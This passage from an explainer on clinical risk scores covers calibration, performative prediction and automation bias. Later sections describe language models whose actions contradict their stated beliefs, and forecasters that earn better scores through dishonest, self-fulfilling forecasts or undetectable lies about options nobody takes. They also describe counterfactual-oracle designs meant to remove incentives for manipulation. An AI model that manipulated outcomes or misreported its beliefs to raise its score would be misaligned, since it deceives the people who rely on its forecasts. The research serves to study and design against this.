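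It is much less clear whether the labels helped anyone graduate. Students just above and just below a cutoff are nearly alike except for their label, so Perdomo and colleagues compared their graduation rates, a method called regression discontinuity. Moving a student from moderate to high risk raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). Moving a student from low to moderate risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). An effect of five points would be large, about the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the data are also compatible with no effect. Because the method only uses students near the cutoffs, it can't show how the label affected the students at greatest risk.

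One possible reason for a weak effect is that a red label came without instructions for helping the student. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically collect data on what they did. Without that data, nobody could learn which kinds of help worked for which students.

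Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools needed individual scores. A tenth of the state's dropouts came from five schools, and once a model had information about schools and districts, adding students' own records improved its predictions only slightly. They argue that directing help by school and district would have done at least as much good. They assume that help works about equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate. If tutoring does far more for some of these students than for others, individual information could still be valuable, but only if it predicted who benefits from tutoring, which the Wisconsin system was not designed to predict.

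### How accurate the score has to be

Wisconsin's scores consistently understated students' chances of graduating, and did so more for white students than for non-white students. Among students who in fact had an 80% chance of graduating on time, white students had scores of around 35% and non-white students had scores closer to 60%. Perdomo and colleagues call the miscalibration benign because the scores put students in the right order, which is all a school needs if it helps the students with the lowest scores first. But the order was wrong between groups, so such a school would have reached white students before non-white students with the same risk.

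Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, defined the accuracy that a given set of decisions needs. Write p̂(X) for the predicted probabilities for a patient with features X, δ for the rule that turns them into an action, and ℓ for the resulting loss. Predictions have *decision calibration* for a set of losses and rules if, for every matching pair in the set,

E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂(X)))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂(X)))]

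Here Y is the real outcome and Ŷ is an imaginary one drawn from the predicted probabilities. The left side is the average loss a hospital would expect if it trusted the predictions, and the right side is the average loss it actually suffers.

Errors in risk scores that cancel out on average are harmless only if the treatment threshold doesn't fall between the scores. Suppose equal numbers of patients have scores of 12% and 20%, but the true rate in both groups is 16%. A hospital with a threshold of 10% treats all of them, as it would if the scores were correct, and it forecasts its losses correctly because the average score is also 16%. A hospital with a threshold of 15% treats only the patients with a score of 20%, although the others' true risk is also above its threshold.

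A hospital gets two guarantees if its own losses are in the set. It can't do better by switching to a decision rule designed for different losses. It also knows in advance the average loss from its decisions, which is useful because hospitals often never learn how a patient fared.

If the set includes every possible decision, decision calibration is the same as full calibration, which is very hard to achieve when there are many possible outcomes. A model that gives separate probabilities for seven skin conditions can produce an enormous number of combinations, and the data needed to check them all can grow exponentially with the number of conditions. But doctors usually choose between a few actions, and Zhao and colleagues proved that if the number of actions is limited, the data needed grows only polynomially, which is far slower. Their method searches for the decision rule on which the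 predictions do worst, shifts the predictions to remove the average error for each action, and repeats.

They tested the correction on images of skin lesions, with a classifier that was right about 90% of the time. In their example, a hospital chose whether to treat, and missing a malignant lesion was the mistake with the largest loss. Before the correction, the hospital's real losses were generally much greater than its predictions implied. Afterwards the two almost matched. The decisions got only slightly better over a wider set of 500 randomly generated loss functions, so the main gain was that the hospital could now anticipate its losses.

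The guarantee applies to averages, and Zhao and colleagues warn against offering it to individual patients. A hospital's overall forecast could be correct even if its patients with a score of 12% had a true risk of 6% and were taking a drug they didn't need, as long as errors for other patients offset this one.

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) measures miscalibration by its effect on decisions. It describes the *calibration decision loss*, the most that any decision-maker could lose by trusting the scores in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. This worst-case measure suits a company that sells one model to many hospitals and doesn't know their thresholds.

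### Readers with information of their own

All of this assumes that the decision depends only on the score. But a hospital keeps a doctor in the process largely because she knows things the model doesn't. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that even a perfectly calibrated score can be hard to use well in that case.

In a hypothetical group of 400 patients, half have a score of 5% and half have a score of 12%. Before looking at the score, the doctor notes whether each patient worries her. The table shows how many develop an infection.

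| | Score of 5% | Score of 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor worried | 8 of 32 (25%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |
| Doctor not worried | 2 of 168 (1%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| All patients | 10 of 200 (5%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, and the doctor's worry also predicts infection, which develops in 17% of the patients who worry her and 4% of the others. But among the patients who worry her, those with the lower score are at higher risk. Perhaps they are taking steroids, which can hide a fever, and the model relies heavily on temperature.

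If the threshold is 20%, the best policy is to treat the worrying patients with a score of 5% and no other patients. A sensible doctor is unlikely to find this policy because she would expect a higher score to strengthen the case for treatment. She would never treat a worrying patient at 5% while leaving an equally worrying one at 12% untreated. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez showed that there are infinitely many situations like this, in which every policy that makes treatment more likely as confidence rises does worse than the best one.

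Their remedy is *human alignment*, which requires that the true risk not fall when the score and the doctor's own confidence both stay the same or rise. A developer can achieve this by calibrating the score separately at each level of the doctor's confidence, just as they might for surgical patients. In the example, the worrying patients would then have scores of 25% and 14%, and the others 1% and 10%. The doctor could simply compare the new score with the threshold, but she would have to record her own opinion before the system could give its score.

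The same two researchers tested the idea with 703 people in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black. They then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI's confidence was perfectly calibrated for the three main groups, but the researchers biased which cards people saw, so that the AI's confidence fitted better with people's own in some groups than in others.

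People whose first guess was wrong reached the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often in the well-aligned groups than in the poorly aligned one. Correcting the AI's confidence for the poorly aligned group cut the largest misalignment by almost half but improved final guesses by only about 2 points. This leaves some doubt about how much a hospital would gain by adjusting its scores, since it can't choose what its doctors notice.

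### Between a score and a recommendation

A recommendation can also change the costs that a doctor faces. If she ignores advice to treat and the patient develops an infection, she may have to explain herself to a review board. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, modelled this as an extra personal cost, Δ, for missing an infection against the system's advice. Her threshold then becomes

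C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN + Δ)

With losses of 1 and 4 and an extra loss of 5, the risk above which the doctor gives the drug falls from 20% to 10%. Suppose she examines the patient, takes the advice into account and estimates the risk at 12%. She will give the drug, even though 12% is below the hospital's threshold of 20%. The advice has therefore influenced her decision more than the information in it justifies.

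McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a system should give such advice less often. A hospital could recommend treatment above 15% and waiting below 5%, and display "no recommendation" in between. The doctor would still learn that the case is borderline, and she could use what she knows without going against a recommendation. They make a similar case for sometimes withholding the score itself, since a doctor may read a high number as advice. Withholding the score loses information, so it helps only when the score would have added little to what the doctor already knew.

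Another intermediate output is a shortlist. A system could rule out most antibiotics and let the doctor choose from the rest, instead of naming one. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with 1,600 people, who played 16,000 rounds of a game about containing a wildfire. At each step, the player chose a burning tile to put out. An AI agent rated every burning tile, and the system allowed only tiles rated close enough to the best one. A setting between 0 and 1 controlled how close. Near 0, players had almost no choice, and at 1 they could choose any burning tile.

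At the best setting, players with the shortlist did about 30% better than players on their own and over 2% better than the AI agent alone. Most of the 30% gain reflects the agent's skill, since it was much better at the game than unaided players. The 2% gain means that people added something even to a stronger player. The system was designed for situations in which the person can see things the AI can't.

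The players could not choose a tile outside the shortlist, so the shortlist was stricter than a recommendation. A doctor can override "give drug A", but software that removes drug C from the menu has already decided against it. In the game, a bad exclusion only lost the player points. A hospital would need to let doctors choose excluded drugs, and Straitouri and colleagues' results don't show whether the benefit would remain if people could leave the shortlist whenever they liked.

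### When a language model gives both the number and the advice

With a conventional model, the hospital applies the threshold itself, so the advice always follows from the score. A language model can write both the score and the advice as text, and nothing guarantees that they agree.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, to move through a grid of walls, collect a key and reach a goal. In three cases they examined, the model correctly reported when asked that a direction was blocked, but chose that direction anyway.

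They also used the model's internal activity to estimate where it placed itself on the grid, and its choices to estimate which positions it favoured. From these estimates, they calculated how much less value each move had than the best move available on the same information. This gap shrank from 0.467 to 0.268, on a scale specific to the experiment, when the model reasoned before moving. Better information doesn't seem to be the reason, because the model's position became harder to read from its internal activity after reasoning. The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimated preferences predicted only 45% of the model's moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for a random guess among the four directions.

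Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for a similar gap in medical diagnosis. They gave four models the details of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or one of two sets of childhood illnesses. They asked each model for the probability of the condition in one conversation, and in another asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability reflected everything the model had inferred about the patient, the decision would give no further information about whether the patient had the condition.

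In all 16 combinations of model and medical setting, the model's decision contained information about the diagnosis that its stated probability did not. For example, a model could give two patients the same 12% probability of illness but recommend treatment for only one, and patients recommended treatment could turn out to be ill more often than others given the same probability. The extra information was usually modest. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5–6% for DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5. For several combinations there was no measurable improvement. Recalibrating the probabilities did not recover the missing information, because they never contained it.

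The most direct test is to tell a model how bad each kind of error is and check whether it applies the right threshold. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this with nine models and three kinds of question: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment had turned out. They worded each decision in three equivalent ways. One prompt stated a threshold, such as 10%. Another said that a false negative was nine times as bad as a false positive. The third offered a bet that gave nine points for a win and took away one for a loss. They also used ratios of two, four (a 20% threshold) and nineteen.

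GPT-5.6 Terra switched from one option to the other close to the correct threshold, regardless of how the problem was worded. Two weaker models, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B, switched further from the threshold, and the wording affected them more. When the prompt described the decision as a bet, weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% as much power to predict their choices as all their other answers combined.

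The probability a model gives for the same case can vary from one run to the next. Smolin and Wilder had the models Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each attempt. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the model's reasoning. This may explain part of the gap that Yamin and colleagues found between probabilities and decisions, because they asked for the two in separate conversations. A hospital that wants to check a recommendation against a probability should ask for both after the same reasoning.

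Most doctors who ask a language model whether to start antibiotics won't say how bad a missed infection would be compared with a needless prescription. The model will still answer, so its advice will reflect some probability threshold that nobody at the hospital chose. Smolin and Wilder's method estimates that threshold by finding the probability of infection at which the model is equally likely to recommend treating or waiting. If it turned out to be 30%, the model would advise waiting too often for a hospital that considers a missed infection nine times as bad as a needless prescription, because that hospital would want to treat at any probability above 10%.

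## When a prediction changes the outcome it predicts

When hospitals act on a model's score, they can change the patient's risk, which the threshold formula treats as fixed. If a score of 12% leads a doctor to prescribe a drug that prevents 80% of infections, the patient's risk falls to 2.4%, and the 12% will look far too high to anyone who later compares scores with outcomes. Computer scientists call a prediction *performative* if its publication or use changes the outcome it predicts.

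A prediction can help prevent the outcome it predicts or help cause it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both. In the first example, a model predicts that a patient's blood pressure will soon drop. Doctors give fluids and a steroid, and the pressure doesn't drop, so the prediction looks like a false alarm. In the second, a model gives a transplant patient with failing lungs a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient goes without it and dies. After developers retrain the model on such deaths, it gives similar patients a 0% chance.

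Real cases are hard to count because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. For *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, 38 experts reviewed the cases of 1,431 comatose patients who died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. They judged that 913 (64%) had had some chance of recovery. The forecasts came from doctors, not software, and the experts' judgments were also estimates. But if a model were trained on these patients' records, the data would show only that they died.

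A forecast can affect people directly. In an experiment reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people made the same kind of choice five times and learned after each round what an AI had predicted. The AI's method of prediction never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants drifted towards its predictions.

### Retraining until the model stops changing

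Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem its standard mathematical form. Let θ stand for a model's settings, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when people use the model with those settings. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the cases it helps to produce:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a case, with its features and outcome, and ℓ is the loss. In ordinary machine learning D is fixed, but here changing θ changes both the predictions and the cases. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the cases that this one produces. Developers who retrained a stable model on the latest data would get the same model back.

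Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast that a bank run has probability p. Some readers withdraw their money when they see the forecast, so the true probability becomes 0.3 + 0.5p. A forecast of 30% produces a 45% risk. If the newspaper corrects its forecast to 45%, the risk rises to 52.5%, and after another correction to about 56%. The forecasts settle at 60%, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

The forecasts settle because a ten-point change in the forecast moves the risk by only five points. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, it curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl). If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) greatly relaxes the conditions for algorithms that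 minimise regret. Over time, these algorithms do about as well as the best fixed model would have done in hindsight.

A stable forecast matches the outcome it helped to bring about, but that outcome may be bad. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank whose customers respond in a more complicated way, so that forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of failure would each prove correct. Under the paper's formula, a newspaper that started at 59% and kept correcting its forecast would drift down to 10%, while one that started at 61% would drift up to 90%. Both would end with accurate forecasts, but in the second case the bank would probably fail.

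A hospital also can't use stability to judge whether it should have introduced a model at all. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the 2020 framework doesn't consider the case in which nobody uses the model, so it gives no baseline to compare deployment with.

### A harmful model that still ranks patients well

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical example from cancer care. A medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for those with the best chance of living another six months. It uses a model trained on past records, which predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, and stops treating them. But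 fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has excluded the patients who benefited and now treats only those who do not.

With some invented figures, the effect on the model's AUC, its ability to rank patients, looks like this:

| | Slow-growing tumour: alive at six months | Fast-growing tumour: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: the centre treats everyone | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
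| After: it treats only slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.70 |

Under the new policy, twenty more patients die within six months, but the AUC goes up. This happens because the model had already ranked the patients with fast-growing tumours lower, and the policy widened the gap between the groups. Someone who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

The reverse can happen in the infection example. The sorting model described earlier gave 100 patients a 22% risk and 900 patients a 2% risk, with an AUC of 0.73. Suppose the hospital previously gave no preventive antibiotics and now gives the 100 higher-risk patients one that prevents 80% of infections. The drug prevents about 18 infections, but the AUC falls to 0.55, barely better than chance, because the two groups now have similar infection rates.

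Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out how to interpret a change in AUC in a simple setting with two kinds of patient. The hospital in this setting used to treat either everyone or no one, and now treats only one kind.

| Whom the hospital now treats | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
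| Patients with a poor prognosis | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor prognosis | No one | Harm | Benefit |

Treatment changes for only one of the two groups, so if the gap between them widens, either the group with the better prognosis has improved or the other has got worse. The hospital's earlier policy shows which of these happened. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to look for harm after the fact, and do not recommend it in place of a proper trial.

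### Calibration before and after

A calibration check would have revealed the radiotherapy model's error, since the model predicted 50% survival for a group in which 30% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model calibrated on historical data stays calibrated after deployment if and only if, for every kind of patient, either the treatment did not change or the change did not affect the outcome being predicted.

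The reasoning is short. For patients of type x, let π₀(x) be 1 if the hospital treated them before and 0 if it did not, and let π_f(x) be the same for the new policy. Then

change in outcome rate = (π_f(x) − π₀(x)) × (rate if treated − rate if untreated)

If a model is calibrated at both times, its predictions match the outcome rate at both times, so the change in that rate must be zero. One of the two factors must therefore also be zero.

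The proof assumes two kinds of patient, a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, an earlier policy that treated everyone the same, a new policy that does not, and an unchanged mix of patients. With only two kinds of patient, everyone with the same score is of the same kind. In a real hospital, many different patients share a score of 12%, and a new treatment could help some and harm others while leaving the average at 12%.

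The theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts, so van Amsterdam and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that a model calibrated at both times is not useful for treatment decisions. If the cancer centre had stopped giving radiotherapy to the patients with slow-growing tumours, their survival would not have changed, so the model would have stayed calibrated, but the patients would have avoided the side effects.

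A hospital can't monitor a model by its accuracy alone, because accuracy can fall when the model helps patients and hold steady when it harms them. The hospital also needs to track whom it treats and how they fare. Before-and-after comparisons can mislead, because other things change over the same period. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a cluster-randomised trial, in which only some doctors or wards get the model. Such trials are slow and expensive, and Balcarcel and colleagues note that the model may be out of date by the end. Results may also not carry over to other people. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the worst case the people in a sample fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite.

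*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) proposes correcting the accuracy figures instead. In the infection example, 4.4 infections per 100 flagged patients remain after treatment. If the hospital knows from other evidence that the drug prevents 80% of infections, it can calculate that there would have been 22 without treatment, as the model predicted. In the paper's simulations, a 16-point rise in the share of patients treated made the model's positive predictive value look about 65% worse than it was, and the correction recovered the true figure. But the correction needs an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. With observational data, that means assuming that no unrecorded difference between treated and untreated patients has distorted the estimate, and nobody can test that assumption.

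### When the best score goes to a dishonest forecast

So far the forecasts have changed the world by accident. A forecaster who is rewarded for accuracy may also have a reason to change it on purpose. The earlier argument that the Brier score rewards honesty assumed that the event's probability, q, does not depend on the report. In the newspaper example it does, since q = 0.3 + 0.5p. The expected Brier loss is still

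q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

but the forecaster now influences both terms. Substituting for q reduces the whole expression to 0.3 − 0.1p, so a higher forecast always gets a better score.

| Forecast | Resulting probability of a run | Loss from unpredictability, q(1 − q) | Loss from misreporting, (p − q)² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast is 60%, the only forecast that matches the probability it produces. But announcing that a bank run is certain makes the run more likely and therefore easier to predict, which improves the forecaster's score by more than the exaggeration lowers it. In the more complicated example from Oesterheld and colleagues, announcing that a run is certain also gets the best Brier score. It makes the run 94.6% likely and gives an expected loss of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecast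 of 10%.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, the best-scoring report is almost never one that the forecaster would believe after making it. They also found that for events with two outcomes, if the forecaster's influence is limited, some scoring rules bring the best report as close to honesty as anyone likes. But the reward for accuracy under these rules varies enormously. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best report that close to honesty in general.

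A model trained in the usual way on old records gains nothing by influencing the events it predicts, since they have already happened. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways in which an incentive to influence events could still appear. A model might search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score, or market competition might favour models whose forecasts come true by influencing the outcome. A model trained only on old records might also start to exploit its influence once it has some.

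One remedy is to hold the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast, as the newspaper did when it corrected 30% to 45%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that procedures of this kind lead to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. However, these procedures do not steer towards a good outcome. When there are several self-consistent forecasts, the one they reach depends on where they started.

### A separate forecast for each option

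Sometimes no forecast can be correct. Suppose the hospital treats any patient whose score is above 10%, and one patient has a 12% risk without the drug and 2.4% with it. If the model outputs any score above 10%, she gets the drug and her risk is 2.4%, but if it outputs 10% or less, she goes without and her risk is 12%.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, nevertheless proved that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence the data. The two claims are compatible if accuracy is judged on averages. With many such patients, the model could score about 21% of them just above 10% and the rest just below. Only the first group would get the drug, and about 10% of all the patients would develop an infection, as predicted. The scores would pass a test of average accuracy, but treatment would go to patients more or less at random.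 Perdomo also found that accurate predictions of social events are often undesirable.

It makes more sense to ask for two forecasts, the risk without the drug (12%) and the risk with it (2.4%). These are r₀ and r₁ in the earlier formula for the benefit of treatment. Neither depends on what the doctor decides, so both can be correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes forecasts that can be checked from forecasts for options not taken, which cannot.

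That gap gives the forecaster a new way to cheat. Hudson repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm, adapted here to two drugs. Drug A cures 50% of patients and drug B cures 25%, and the doctor will choose whichever has the better forecast. If the forecaster reports honestly, the doctor chooses drug A, whose results are as unpredictable as a coin toss, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If the forecaster claims that drug A cures only 20%, the doctor chooses drug B, and an honest forecast for drug B gets a better expected score of −0.56. The lie goes undetected because no patient takes drug A.

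Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and scoring each one relative to the others. If both forecasters lie about drug A, they tie at zero, but either could do better by telling the truth. The doctor, who believes the more favourable forecast for each drug, would then choose drug A, and the honest forecaster would win by 0.22 points. A forecaster no longer gains by steering the doctor towards a more predictable drug, because that would raise both scores equally. Hudson proves that only such zero-sum scoring can achieve this without building the doctor's own preferences into the score, and infers that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

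In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained without competition became very accurate about the actions people chose, but their accuracy across all the actions fell and users stopped benefiting from further training. Models trained to compete kept becoming more accurate across all the actions, and users kept benefiting. Nobody has shown the same result in a realistic setting, and the proofs assume that the forecasters have the same information. Forecasters also have little incentive to be honest about options that nobody takes, unless the doctor sometimes picks at random among the acceptable options.

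### Answers that nobody reads

In AI safety writing, an *oracle* is an AI system that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Most of the time, people switch the oracle off without rewarding it, then read its answer. Occasionally, at random, an automatic system hides the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the oracle with a proper scoring rule. The oracle therefore can't gain by influencing readers, and its best strategy is to predict what would happen if its answer stayed hidden.

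Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 without a published forecast, the trained network predicts 6, and publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

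A prediction that ignores its own effect on the outcome is often the right kind for a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prove wrong because someone acted on them. A doctor deciding whether to intervene likewise wants to know what will happen if she does not. But an investor who wants to know what a company will actually earn gets the wrong number if the prediction affects those earnings.

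The design also needs outcomes that a machine can check without anyone reading the answer. If the question is whether a treatment works, somebody has to give the treatment even when the answer is hidden. People must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which they read the second oracle's answer. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so it learns slowly if they are rare.

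A hospital could do something similar by withholding scores from randomly chosen patients. Ansari and colleagues discuss this as a way to measure accuracy, but object that withholding scores may put those patients at risk once doctors rely on the model. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids real erasures by confining them to the world model that the oracle uses for planning, but the oracle's answers are then only as accurate as that world model.

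*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) takes a broader approach, in which the effects of a prediction on the world never influence which predictor the developers train or keep. This forbids even choosing between versions of a model by their errors after deployment, which many hospitals would regard as good practice. A cancer centre that tried several models and kept the one with the highest AUC could easily end up with the one that led doctors to withhold radiotherapy from the wrong patients. A predictor developed under this rule can still learn about consequences and answer questions about them. It trains on a fixed dataset, so it gains nothing in that training run by manipulating future data. The safety proof for its use also depends on an adequate guardrail around the predictor.

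## How people respond to scores, recommendations and wrong advice

A person sees most scores and recommendations before they affect anyone else, and can accept a wrong one or reject a right one. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An *error of commission* is following wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes an antibiotic the chart recommends even though the patient's record lists an allergy to it. An *error of omission* is missing a problem because the system didn't point it out. For example, a doctor might move on from a feverish, confused patient because no alert has appeared.

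Complacency is a related problem in which people monitor the system less closely. A doctor who has seen a hundred correct alerts may stop checking temperatures herself, which does no harm until the system makes a mistake. Automation bias affects the decision she then makes. Complacency can explain many errors of omission, but a doctor can make an error of commission while paying full attention, if she reads the evidence against the advice and assumes the computer knows better. She may also look at the evidence without taking it in, so a reminder to check the record is most useful to a doctor who hasn't looked at it.

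### Students with an imperfect aid

Much of this research goes back to *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), in which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students perform a simplified flying task. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The students had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their plane passed a landmark on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

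Out of 100 events, the aid gave no output on six and a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events on which it gave no output, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the gauge or map that contradicted them was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six wrong instructions.

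On average, these students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

Even so, students with the aid did better overall. The table gives the average number of correct responses. Skitka's totals imply the 6.0, since students without the aid received no wrong instructions.

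| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 | −2.3 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 | −3.9 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

A correct instruction raised a student's chance of responding correctly by about 13 percentage points, and a failure of the aid lowered it by about 52 points. The aid failed on 12% of events. If it had failed on 20%, it would have done as much harm as good. This assumes that students would have relied just as much on a worse aid and that every event is equally important. The second assumption would be a poor one in a cockpit or a hospital.

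Professional pilots make similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system gave a false alarm of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire that they could check. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, although they later said in a questionnaire that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

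### Status displays and command displays

A system could describe the situation without giving instructions, which would leave people less to follow. Aircraft icing is a good test of this, because ice can stall either the wing or the tail, and the two stalls need nearly opposite responses. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a *status display* that showed where the ice was, and nine had a *command display* that showed how to respond.

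Accurate information from either a status display or a command display helped pilots. Inaccurate information made them perform worse than pilots with no aid, and this effect was larger with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. The stall rate was 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

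A status display differs slightly from a score because it gives a diagnosis instead of a probability. But both leave the reader to choose a response, which requires thinking about the situation. A pilot with a command display can skip this step.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar difference in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen participants chose which friendly units should attack which enemy targets. One form of support organised the information they needed, and three others recommended choices. When the automation was fairly reliable overall, its occasional mistakes reduced accuracy more when it recommended choices than when it organised information. When it was less reliable, its mistakes reduced accuracy with both kinds of support.

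In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments, using the four stages of automation described earlier. More automation improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload, but it also made people perform worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when a system went from analysing information to selecting an action, which is roughly the step from a score to a recommendation. The location of this boundary is only approximate because it rests on 18 experiments. Moving from scores to recommendations may still be worthwhile for the gain in routine performance if failures are rare and not too harmful.

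### The same advice as an instruction or a flag

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger experiment on the form of advice, with 438 clinicians and 516 people without medical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, all about men in mental health emergencies, and decided in each case whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the man as Black or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

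One group had no AI advice. The other four had advice from a biased or unbiased version of GPT-2, a small language model, both trained by the researchers. The biased version was much more likely to suggest the police for Black or Muslim men. The researchers showed some participants the suggestion as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag if the model had marked the call for risk of violence, and no flag if it suggested medical help.

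Adam and colleagues reported their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If participants called the police for 40% of white men, for example, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 51% of Black men.

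The table shows how race and religion affected the odds of calling the police. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Group | Clinicians / non-experts in the group | Black compared with white: clinicians / non-experts | Muslim compared with religion not mentioned: clinicians / non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 102 / 108 | 0.84 / 1.10 | 0.85 / 0.73 |
| Unbiased instruction | 87 / 114 | 0.72 / 0.89 | 0.98 / 1.07 |
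| Biased instruction | 90 / 103 | 1.54* / 1.55* | 1.49* / 1.72* |
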